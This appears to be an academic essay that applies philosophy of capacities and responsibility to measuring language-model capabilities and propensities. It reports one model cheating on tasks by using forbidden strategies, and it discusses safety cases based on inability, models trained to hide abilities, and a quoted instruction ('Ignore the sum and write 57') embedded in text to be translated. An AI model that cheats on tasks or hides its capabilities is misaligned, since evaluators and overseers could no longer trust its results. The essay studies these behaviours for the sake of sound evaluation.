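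Libertarians, who believe in free will and think determinism would rule it out, would look for a possible situation with exactly the same past and laws of nature in which Blanking John gives the answer. Smith doesn't assume there is one. He begins with situations in which the past or the laws differ slightly, because he expects it would become clear along the way if his examples required exactly the same past and laws.

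The size of the change needed doesn't seem to explain why Blanking John could have answered and Ignorant John, who would have had to learn something, could not. Suppose Blanking John went blank because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Getting rid of the scientist might be a bigger change than giving Ignorant John the missing information, yet Blanking John is still the one with the capacity.

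Smith next sets aside everything that could affect what the two men think, except the relevant properties of their brains. But a tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might make the answer pop into his head, as it did with Fluky John. This change might be smaller than the one that would have stopped Blanking John from going blank.

Smith concludes that no single possible situation can show that a person has a capacity. Someone with the capacity to answer a question would also have answered many slight variations on it, such as the same question reworded or asked at another moment. Blanking John would have answered these too, while Ignorant John and Fluky John would have failed systematically. Similarly, a pupil who goes blank when asked for 58 + 67 could have done the sum if she would have got 57 + 68, 58 + 76 and the original sum a minute later right. A pupil who can't carry might have guessed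 125, but she would have got most of the others wrong.

Smith adds that the correct answers must have a common source. If John had a separate brain state for each exact wording of each question, and these states had nothing in common, he might answer correctly every time, but Smith would not call this a rational capacity. Manley and Wasserman's account, which relies on proportions alone, has no such condition. The overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models probably meet it, since the answers share a source, even if that source is messy.

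Smith also doesn't specify a stimulus. Whittle defends this choice with Manley and Wasserman's example of a loquacious person, who is disposed to talk but not in response to anything in particular. Smith's account can therefore cover the capacity to decide, which is hard to fit into Vihvelin's formula.

### Philosopher X and the late train

Whittle's main objection is that Smith doesn't say which possible situations belong in the range. In her example, Johanna is like Blanking John except that chronic shyness makes her choke whenever a certain philosopher, X, is around. X's train is late, but he arrives just in time to hear her answer, and she goes blank. In many similar situations the train is a little later and Johanna answers well, with the knowledge and skills she actually has. By Smith's test, then, she could have answered. Whittle thinks she could not, just as a person with a severe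 phobia of spiders cannot think rationally in front of one.

Smith could reply that X's arrival changes Johanna herself. It makes her extremely nervous, and while she is nervous she lacks the structure that produces good answers in the other situations. Whittle accepts that this fits our intuitions about Johanna. But Smith would then be holding her nervousness fixed when he asks what she could have done, and he would need a reason not to hold Black's device fixed when he asks what Jones could have done. (The device would have forced Jones to kill the Mayor if he had wavered, but he never wavered.)

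*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* raises a similar objection using interveners who would help an agent rather than stop him. Suppose a speaker has an implant that would supply any word she was about to forget. She seems able to speak without notes, even on a day when the implant never intervenes. The paper argues that such idle helpers sometimes affect what capacities an agent has, and that there is no principled reason to count them while ignoring idle devices like Black's.

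Smith's discussion of the reckless drinker suggests a better reply. Her bad judgment might be due to self-hatred that she can neither acknowledge nor get rid of. To find out, Smith first ignores her emotions and asks whether she would judge correctly in a range of similar situations. If so, she has the capacity to judge correctly. He then takes her emotions into account and asks again. If she would no longer judge correctly across the range, he concludes that her self-hatred explains the mistake, and he doesn't blame her.

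This procedure gives a sensible result for Johanna, since it implies that she has the capacity to answer and that her nervousness explains why she didn't. But it gives the wrong result for Jones. Once we take the device into account, Jones would kill the Mayor in every situation in the range, so the procedure implies that the device explains the killing, even though the device did nothing. An explanation of what Jones did has to mention what actually led him to do it, and we can't always learn this from facts about other possible situations.

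The choice of situations therefore depends on what one wants to know, but it is not arbitrary. A conference organizer can ignore X when judging whether Johanna knows enough to give a talk, but not when deciding whether to invite them both. For this purpose, we can say that she can answer questions, but not in front of X. Blame is harder because it seems to require a single verdict on whether she could have done better.

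Hieronymi doubts that the capacities Smith describes matter to blame. Suppose she has a heart attack. In many similar situations she would not have had one, and the structure of her cardiovascular system may explain why not. In Smith's sense, she had the capacity not to have a heart attack, but it doesn't follow that whether she had one was up to her. Blanking John is in a worse position, because Smith accepts that a culpable failure may ultimately have no explanation except one from brain science, and a person has no way to prevent such a failure.

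She also points out that an isolated failure reveals less about a person than a recurring one. If the reckless drinker would have judged correctly in most similar situations, her mistake was a little fluky, and others need not hold it against her for long. If she would make the same mistake repeatedly, it should affect their relations with her much more, even though by Smith's test this drinker could not have done better.

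### Recognizing a reason and reacting to it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also explain responsibility by how people would respond to reasons in various possible situations, but they test the mechanism that actually produced the action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they start from the idea that an agent controls an action if it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. This gives them a reason to ignore Black's device, since Jones's ordinary deliberation produced the killing and the device played no part. They don't need to claim that Jones could have done otherwise.

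They distinguish between *receptivity*, the capacity to recognize reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to choose in accordance with the reasons one recognizes. Cohen and Handfield observe that these capacities closely resemble Smith's pair. The reckless drinker fails in receptivity, and the weak-willed drinker in reactivity. *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* interprets both capacities as dispositions, which would make the theory close to new dispositionalism, but Michael McKenna disputes this interpretation.

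The mechanism doesn't have to respond to every sufficient reason, because a weak-willed person can be responsible for an action even though she failed to respond to one. But responding in some possible situation is not enough. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who passes this weaker test, since one sort of reason would have stopped him from stealing, but who doesn't seem responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A thief who would be deterred by a fine of exactly $100, but not by one of $90 or $200, doesn't seem to understand why a fine is a reason not to steal.

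Their solution requires the mechanism to recognize reasons regularly, including some moral reasons, but to react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. They argue that a mechanism that reacts to one such reason can also react to the reason the agent actually has.

Smith's argument about John counts against this. If one lucky flash doesn't show that Ignorant John could have answered, one reaction should not show that a person can react to reasons in general. A compulsive drinker who would put down her glass only if the house were on fire would pass the test for reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire would activate a different mechanism, but they would then have to explain how to tell mechanisms apart. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue that receptivity and reactivity each divide into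 at least two subsystems. If so, someone might react well to one type of reason and badly to another.

### Writing totals in words

This distinction helps describe how language models follow instructions. Suppose a user tells a model, "If the total is over 100, write it in words." The model should then answer 58 + 67 with "one hundred and twenty-five" and 23 + 34 with "57". If we treat the instruction as a reason, recognizing it includes telling that it applies only to the larger total, and reacting to it means writing that total in words. A model that fails to carry the 1 and writes "one hundred and fifteen" has added incorrectly but still followed the instruction.

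One answer shows very little. A model that always writes numbers in words will get 58 + 67 right, and a model that always uses digits will get 23 + 34 right. Following Smith, a tester should look at a whole range of variations:

- She can change the numbers, and include totals of exactly 100 and 101 to see whether the model applies the limit precisely.
- She can reword the instruction as "Spell out any total above 100", which should make no difference.
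- She can move the instruction to the end of the prompt or to an earlier message, which should also make no difference.
- She can raise the limit to 200, after which the model should answer "125" in digits.

Harding and Sharadin make similar changes to find out what an output is directed at, but here the tester changes the instruction as well as the sum. Smith also requires the responses to have a common source. They would lack one if the model had memorized suitable responses to the exact wordings in a popular test, as it could have, much as the imaginary John has a separate state for each question. New wordings would probably reveal this. A tester with access to the network could also check whether the same components carry the information about the limit in every wording.

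A model can also comply with an instruction without following it. Cohen and Handfield imagine a man who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places. During a competition, a device implanted in him takes control of his vocal cords and makes him recite the right digits. He hasn't exercised his capacity, because it didn't cause the result. Likewise, if a model writes large totals in words just as often after the tester deletes the instruction to do so, its success is no evidence that it follows instructions. The same is true if a separate program converts the model's digits into words.

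### Incapacity, lapse and override

If the model answers "125", there are several possible reasons why the instruction failed. The model may be unable to tell that the instruction applies, or unable to write numbers in words. It may be able to do both and have made an isolated mistake. Or another instruction may have overridden this one, for example if the company that supplies the model added "Use digits for all numbers" to every prompt.

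A tester can distinguish these failures by testing each part separately. The figures below are invented. In the first results column, half the totals are over 100, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns cover only totals over 100.

| Type of failure | Says correctly whether the user's instruction applies | Writes a given number in words | Follows the user's instruction when the company's is also present | Follows the user's instruction on its own |
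|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity to recognize | 52% | 99% | 8% | 9% |
| Incapacity to comply | 98% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Lapse | 98% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Override | 98% | 99% | 10% | 97% |

A model's statements about an instruction may not match its behavior, so the first column of results is only indirect evidence of recognition. Probing the model's activations could provide more evidence. If the activations encoded that the total was over 100 even when the model answered in digits, the failure would probably have come after recognition. The tester would still have to change those activations to test whether the model used this information in applying the instruction.

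The model that lapses is like Blanking John, since it gets nearly all the similar cases right. An engineer may be able to explain its lapses by examining the network's internals. If the network gave "one" the highest probability as the first token of the answer but the sampling step picked a digit, the random draw explains the lapse. If the mistake recurs without random sampling, something about that prompt must be causing it.

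A model that answers "125" is right to override the user's instruction if the company's instructions are supposed to take priority. The user's instruction is then like a masked disposition, since it takes effect again once someone deletes the company's instruction. The tester can also swap the order of the two instructions, and then swap who gives them. If the model always follows the later instruction, position determines its answer. If it follows whichever instruction the company gives, in either position, it is responding to the instruction's source.

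Watson's approach to weakness of will suggests also judging such failures by comparing the model with a normal standard. The model has no special weakness if nearly every comparable model also ignores the user when the company's instruction is present, but it falls short if the others follow whichever instruction has priority and it does not. This comparison can help someone choose a model, but it doesn't establish whether this model had the capacity to do better.

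Some of the cheating in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol was a failure to follow instructions, because METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that a task forbids. A high rate of cheating could have several explanations. Sol might not have recognized that a strategy was forbidden, it might have recognized this but lapsed, or the goal of passing might have overridden the prohibition. A tester could ask the model beforehand whether each strategy was allowed, then give it easier and harder versions of the same task. If it knew the rules but broke them mainly when an honest solution was hard to find, an override would be the most likely of these explanations.

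### Keeping to an instruction

A model may follow an instruction at first and later stop. Cohen and Handfield think that Smith's two capacities don't account for a similar failure in people. They imagine a diner who struggles to choose from a menu but finally decides on the salmon and orders it. As other delicious dishes go past, he starts to doubt that salmon was best. He needs *resolve*, the capacity to maintain an intention once formed. If he calls the waiter back to change his order, he shows a kind of weakness of will, even if he is acting on his latest judgment about what to eat.

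With a language model, the instruction usually remains in the text that the model processes, so following it at the twentieth sum is more like rereading a note than keeping a resolution. A tester can still measure how well compliance lasts. Suppose a model follows the instruction 96% of the time and its lapses are independent. In a conversation with twenty sums over 100, it has only about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of following the instruction every time. A lapse at the end of one conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model becomes less likely to follow the instruction as the conversation continues.

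To find out, the tester should compare the first answer with the twentieth over many conversations. If the model complies 96% of the time at both points, the length of the conversation probably makes no difference. If compliance falls from 99% to 60%, something about long conversations is interfering. In that case, she could repeat the instruction just before the twentieth sum. If compliance returns to 99%, the model still has the capacities to recognize and comply with the instruction, but is less reliable at keeping to it over a long conversation.

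### A reason or a form of words?

Someone might object that a model could pass all these tests and still not treat an instruction as a reason. *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* quotes Peter van Inwagen's contrast between understanding French and speaking it. A person who knows French and hears it will understand it "willy-nilly", whether she likes it or not, but she doesn't speak it willy-nilly, because speaking is something she originates. A model that complies with a prompt seems more like the listener, and as Keshet argued, random sampling doesn't change this.

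A narrower objection is that the model responds only to the form of the words. Suppose a user asks it to translate the sentence "Ignore the sum and write 57" into French. A human translator would recognize that she should translate the sentence rather than obey it. If the model writes "57", it has responded to what looks like an instruction without recognizing that nobody was telling it to write 57. BERT similarly relied on cues such as shared words.

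Testing can answer this narrower objection. If a model translates quoted commands but follows real ones, ignores differences in wording, and gives priority to the right source, it is responding to much more than form. Its responses would also form the sort of understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require for recognizing reasons.

Van Inwagen's contrast is harder to answer, but responding to a reason may not require deliberation. Cohen and Handfield discuss Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who wrongly judges that she ought to stay in graduate school. Sadness and restlessness eventually lead her to leave. Arpaly considers this rational, because Emily's feelings are a reliable guide to what she would have concluded if she had judged correctly. If Arpaly is right, Emily responds to the reasons for leaving without recognizing them as reasons. A model might likewise respond to the reasons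 behind an instruction without asking itself whether to comply. (Cohen and Handfield are sympathetic to this view of rationality but don't commit themselves to it, and Emily, unlike a model, clearly has interests that give her reasons to leave.)

A more demanding test would check whether the model responds to the purpose of the instruction. Suppose the user explains that she wants numbers written as words because her pupils are learning to spell them, and later asks for a total to paste into a spreadsheet. A person who understood her purpose would give the total in digits, or at least ask. A model that did the same would be responding to her reason for the instruction as well as to the instruction. Failure would be less informative, because a literal-minded clerk might also write the total in words, and would have a reason for doing so, since those were the instructions.

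Even a model that passed this test might not care about the pupils or have any choice about complying. This matters for Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which is about when people are responsible and so requires that the mechanism be the agent's own and respond to some moral reasons. A teacher who wants to know whether the model can follow her instructions needs to know only how reliably it responds to what she means and which other instructions would stop it from doing so.

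## What a capability claim should state and how it could be measured

A teacher who reads that a model "can add four-digit numbers" doesn't yet know whether her pupils will get correct answers from it. If a capability is a disposition, this short claim leaves out most of what would make it true or false. A complete version covers six things:

- The *bearer* is the thing that has the capability. It may be an architecture with particular weights, or a product that also includes instructions, filters and tools.
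- The *stimulus* is the kind of request that should bring out the response, including which sums it covers and whether it explains how to add.
- The *background conditions* are everything else that affects the answer, such as the sampling method and how much working the model may write.
- The *success condition* is the standard for a correct output, together with a rule for handling refusals.
- The *required proportion* is how often the bearer must succeed, and over which cases.
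- The *evidence for a stable basis* is the reason to think that success comes from something lasting in the bearer, and not from luck, a helpful prompt or a memorized test.

Evidence is normally a reason to believe a claim rather than part of it. But a disposition needs a basis, and readers can't judge whether there is one if they have only a score. Here is the claim about four-digit numbers in full, once for a model and once for a homework service built on it, with invented figures:

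| Part of the claim | The model | The homework service |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | One exact version of the weights and architecture | The service on 1 October 2026, with its instructions, filter and calculator |
| Stimulus | A prompt that gives two four-digit numbers and asks for their sum without explaining how to add | Any question in which a pupil asks for the sum of two four-digit numbers |
| Background conditions | No tools, at most 200 tokens of working, always the most probable token | The usual settings, which pupils cannot change |
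| Success condition | The final number is the exact sum; the tester reports refusals separately | The pupil sees the exact sum; refusals and hints are failures |
| Required proportion | 99% of all such sums, and 99% of those in which every column carries | 99% of the sums that pupils ask for |
| Evidence for a stable basis | The rate holds for new sums and new wordings | The rate holds from week to week, and the company announces any change of model or tools |

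Either claim can be true without the other, because the calculator may do the adding for the service, or the service's instructions may limit the model to hints. The date matters more for the service, because a company can change the service's components quickly. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) therefore limits its claims about the size of some effects to one client version, model snapshot and date.

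Published claims are usually much less specific. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. For example, a study might test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and conclude in its abstract that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". Of the papers whose full text they could examine, 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

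Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the audit doesn't show that a better model would have passed. They propose a 13-item checklist whose three core items are the exact model version, the scope of the capability claim and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these three items would take about two sentences and would identify the bearer and some of the background conditions. Readers would still need to know what proportion of successes the claim requires and why they should expect the result to last.

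### Why "it cannot" needs more evidence

Harding and Sharadin require only that some set of background conditions reliably brings out an ability, so a tester can show that a model can add by finding one such set. To show that it can't, the tester would have to rule out every set, and nobody can try them all. When the claim specifies the conditions, showing that a model lacks an ability is not much harder than showing that it has one. If the homework service gets 10 of 100 randomly chosen questions wrong, that is strong evidence that it doesn't meet a 99% standard, even if the model might do better with another prompt.

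Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three reasons why a model may fail at something it is competent to do:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank compared two tests of grammar. In one, they asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The second test often produced better results, because it didn't require an explicit judgment about grammar.
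- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", but after more steps it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".
- Another process may interfere. Nanda's network already had a general circuit for modular addition while its memorized answers were still spoiling its results on new sums.

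Giving a model more computation is a doubtful example of removing an obstacle. Someone who can multiply large numbers only on paper doesn't have a hidden ability to multiply them in her head. It is simpler to say that she has one ability and lacks the other. A complete capability claim should therefore state how much working the model may write.

A single failure can also have a trivial cause, such as random variation, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026). Repeating the test helps with random variation. If a model fails 299 independent attempts in a row, a tester can rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 failures. These figures apply only to the prompts and settings tested, and no number of failures can rule out every success rate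 above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines solvable and practically unsolvable problems relative to a computing budget. A claim that a model cannot do something should likewise state a budget, such as 1,000 attempts of a certain length.

Evidence of inability matters most for dangerous capabilities. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such an argument needs if it relies on inability:

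1. A *red team*, whose job is to look for ways to cause harm, has identified strategies that would lead to unacceptable outcomes.
2. It has designed safer substitute tasks, such that a system that fails at them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails at the substitute tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities those tasks require.
5. The system will still fail at the tasks if it learns or changes while in use.
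6. The red team is about as good as users and the AI systems themselves at finding harmful strategies.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because failure after fine-tuning might only mean that the fine-tuning was poor. To check this, a tester could train a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then see whether the same fine-tuning recovers it. Even if this works, the fine-tuning might not recover abilities hidden by a different kind of training.

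A system's refusals do not show that it lacks a capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument that a system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The evidence offered is training that makes the system refuse in the scenarios tested. But someone who can modify the system may be able to undo that training, so the refusals support at most a claim about what the unmodified system will do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less important as systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a system will not use its capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

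### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues make the dispositional view into a programme for measurement. They define a capability as a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, and a *propensity* as one that varies with incentives. The number of digits in a sum is a demand, while a user's plea that she will lose her job without an answer is an incentive. In both cases, the aim is to estimate

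p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the relevant features of the context, π, and the relevant properties of the system, θ. The measurement has four steps. The tester specifies the system, proposes which features of the context affect the behaviour, measures those features without looking at the system's results, and then varies them to see how the probability changes.

In the arithmetic example, v is a correct final answer, and π includes the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. The result is a curve or surface instead of a single score. One might summarize it by the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. The method would distinguish the two models that each got 970 of 1,000 sums right. As the number of carrying columns rises from zero to four, the model with scattered errors stays at 97%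 accuracy, while the other stays at 100% through three columns and falls to zero at four.

Their other example is a propensity for honesty under pressure. The behaviour v is giving procedural advice that the system's rules forbid. The features in π are how well the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable her situation seems, and whether someone seems to be monitoring the conversation. The tester varies these features within ethical limits and records how the probability of v changes.

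This design seems good for measuring compliance with rules but poor for measuring honesty, because a system could withhold the forbidden advice by lying that it doesn't know the answer. For honesty, v should be something like asserting a claim when the system's other answers show that it has information against that claim.

It is useful to distinguish demands from incentives, but one feature of a task can be both. Making a programming task longer makes it harder and may also make cheating more attractive, as might have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. A falling success rate would then reflect both a limited capability and a propensity to cheat, so the tester would again have to report honest attempts separately.

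Voudouris and colleagues compare an ordinary benchmark score to an absurd way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone dips several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into the tea, and records whether each reacts. Five of the eight do, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the number depends on which objects happened to be available, and it can't be extended to temperatures outside the tested range. They also complain that benchmarks often don't specify whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it.

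The comparison slightly understates the value of benchmarks with a clear purpose. If a payroll office tests a model on a random sample of its own sums, the average score is a good estimate of how many errors to expect, but it doesn't predict how accurate the model will be on longer sums.

A more sophisticated method, *item response theory*, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

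e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

This gives a 50% chance of a correct answer when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. Voudouris and colleagues object that, without a theory of what makes questions hard, a high difficulty value b means only that many systems got the question wrong. Two questions could have the same difficulty for different reasons, and nobody would know how to write a third one equally difficult. The estimates also depend on which other systems took the test, whereas a system's capability does not.

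Part of this dependence is harmless. Suppose analysts set the average ability at zero, and one model scores 1. If they add stronger systems and reset the average to zero, the same model might score 0 without having changed any of its answers. Only the zero point has moved, as in a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin. The dependence is more serious if the new systems find different questions hard, because the estimated distances between the original models may also change. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that ability estimates are independent of the population only under certain conditions, including that the questions behave the same way for different groups of systems.

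The Rasch model gives equal ability to any systems that get the same total on the same questions, so it can't distinguish the two models that scored 970. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a map of models and questions, on which the distance between a model and a question affects the model's chance of success. The model that can't handle repeated carrying should end up far from the 30 sums it gets wrong. An analyst would still have to look at those sums to discover that they all involve repeated carrying. The criticism by Voudouris and colleagues is therefore strongest against analysts who look only at the numbers. Voudouris and colleagues themselves say that item response theory works well when psychologists combine it with a theory of difficulty.

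Their method depends on having such a theory, and they admit that AI researchers mostly lack one. They hope that a good theory would let testers extrapolate from safe tasks to dangerous ones, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. But extrapolation is reliable only if the system keeps working in the same way. GPT-J, for example, seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones.

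### A place in a network

Freiesleben proposes a different foundation, the *nomological* account that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. On this account, the meaning of a term such as "reasoning" comes from its place in a network of laws and expected correlations that connect it to other capabilities and to observable results. Nobody has to assume that anything inside the model corresponds to reasoning. The method has four stages:

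1. Researchers set out the network before writing any tests. Reasoning might include continuing sequences and solving logical syllogisms, and it should go together with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
2. They write a benchmark for each task, such as continuing 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They check that the questions are representative, that the results agree with other tests of the same task and, where the score is meant to predict some practical outcome, that it does.
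3. They combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and check across many models whether it correlates with other capabilities as expected.
4. If it does not, they revise the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, since people will interpret "reasoning" in the human sense when it is applied to a model. He acknowledges that the theory may not fit language models. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would conflict with the theory. A network of predicted relations between abilities at least makes such a conflict visible. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles differ markedly from their rankings on LMArena,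 where people choose the answers they prefer. This counts against either test only if there was reason to expect the two to agree.

Freiesleben agrees with Voudouris and colleagues that one average on one benchmark is not enough to support a capability claim, but they disagree about what would be. A response curve can describe a single model, whereas correlations between capabilities require a population of models. Those correlations might change as developers release new models, so the complaint about item response theory applies to them too. However, nobody has a convincing list of the demands that make reasoning hard, so it is unclear what a tester should vary to produce a response curve for it. The dispositional method is the better choice for addition, where digits and carries are easy to count, but the network of correlations gives researchers a starting point for measuring reasoning.

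Voudouris and colleagues require that a capability have an inner basis but not that anyone find it, so the requirement affects testing less than one might expect. It matters more for deciding what counts as the same capability. If a developer replaced a model with a calculator behind an identical interface, all the correlations could stay the same, but the disposition would now belong to the calculator.

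### Too little or too much

More of a capability is usually better, but people can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore extend item response theory to propensities by giving each question an ideal band. One question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A very reckless system will choose the third and a very cautious one the first. On a scale of risk aversion where −3 is extremely reckless and +3 extremely cautious, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The probability of choosing correctly is

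A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the ends of the band, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, and A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and one at 3 only about 4% of the time. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to an ordinary model of capability.

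The researchers wrote easy questions for four propensities, so that mistakes would come from bias and not from difficulty. They tested 12 models with instructions to show each propensity to different degrees, and without them. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking (−2.79). Most models followed the instructions closely, with correlations of at least 0.9 between the requested and measured levels, but Nemo hardly responded to instructions about introversion (0.12).

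This result makes it important for a claim to name the bearer of the propensity. If instructions can move a model from one end of a scale to the other, a score describes the model together with its instructions. The model alone has a default propensity and a disposition to adopt others. A company that changes the model's instructions would need to measure the propensity again, even if the weights stayed the same.

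Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a program to predict this from ratings of what each question demands. On six ordinary benchmarks, they measured how often the program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Adding propensities to the ratings improved this rate by 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks left out of training, and by a statistically insignificant 0.15 points on benchmarks included in it. The gain is small, but propensities should matter relatively little for exam questions.

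*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, altruism and a need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and another judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. Only 30.5% of its judgments matched exactly, although 83.2% were within one level at both ends. Each question is supposed to separate two neighbouring levels, so an error of one level matters. The comparison tests the questions and has not yet produced measurements of any AI system's propensities.

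Models may also lack propensities stable enough to measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gave nine models five paraphrases of the same moral scenarios. The rate at which a model gave a particular verdict varied by as much as 99 percentage points between paraphrases, and for eight of the nine models it varied by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. A propensity can be real and still depend on wording, but a claim about it then has to specify the wording or be based on an average over many paraphrases.

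### The same score by different means

Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has a general method for addition with one that relies on a giant table of memorized sums. They would call only the first competent, even if its method were nothing like a human's. If the table contains all 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, both models meet every condition in the complete claim about four-digit numbers, and the table is as stable and intrinsic as the method. On the dispositional view, both models can add four-digit numbers, but the second has a more local ability.

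Voudouris and colleagues would find the difference by increasing the number of digits, since the table is useless for five-digit sums. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) reports that a similar change exposed a real difference. A neural network and a Bayesian model had performed similarly at learning artificial languages, but the score covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. On longer strings, the network could no longer predict where the string should end, because it hadn't learned to count.

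Freiesleben classes narrow skills such as continuing a sequence as tasks, and he would presumably class addition as one too. He would look at related tasks before crediting either model with a broader capability for arithmetic. If the model with the table failed at subtraction and multiplication, he would suspect that the addition benchmark was measuring memory. But a network that can only add, even by a general method, would also fail at subtraction and multiplication. Those failures would be a reason to deny that it is good at arithmetic, but not that it can add.

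Researchers can also look at how the models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts still contain information about capability when a benchmark's scores no longer separate the models. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. If two models don't write out their reasoning, researchers would need evidence about their circuits.

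How much testing a model needs depends on how it will be used. A shop that adds only four-digit prices can stop once it has tested a representative sample of those sums, because it has no reason to prefer a model that uses a general method of addition. A developer who plans to fine-tune the model on longer sums has good reason to find out whether it uses that method.
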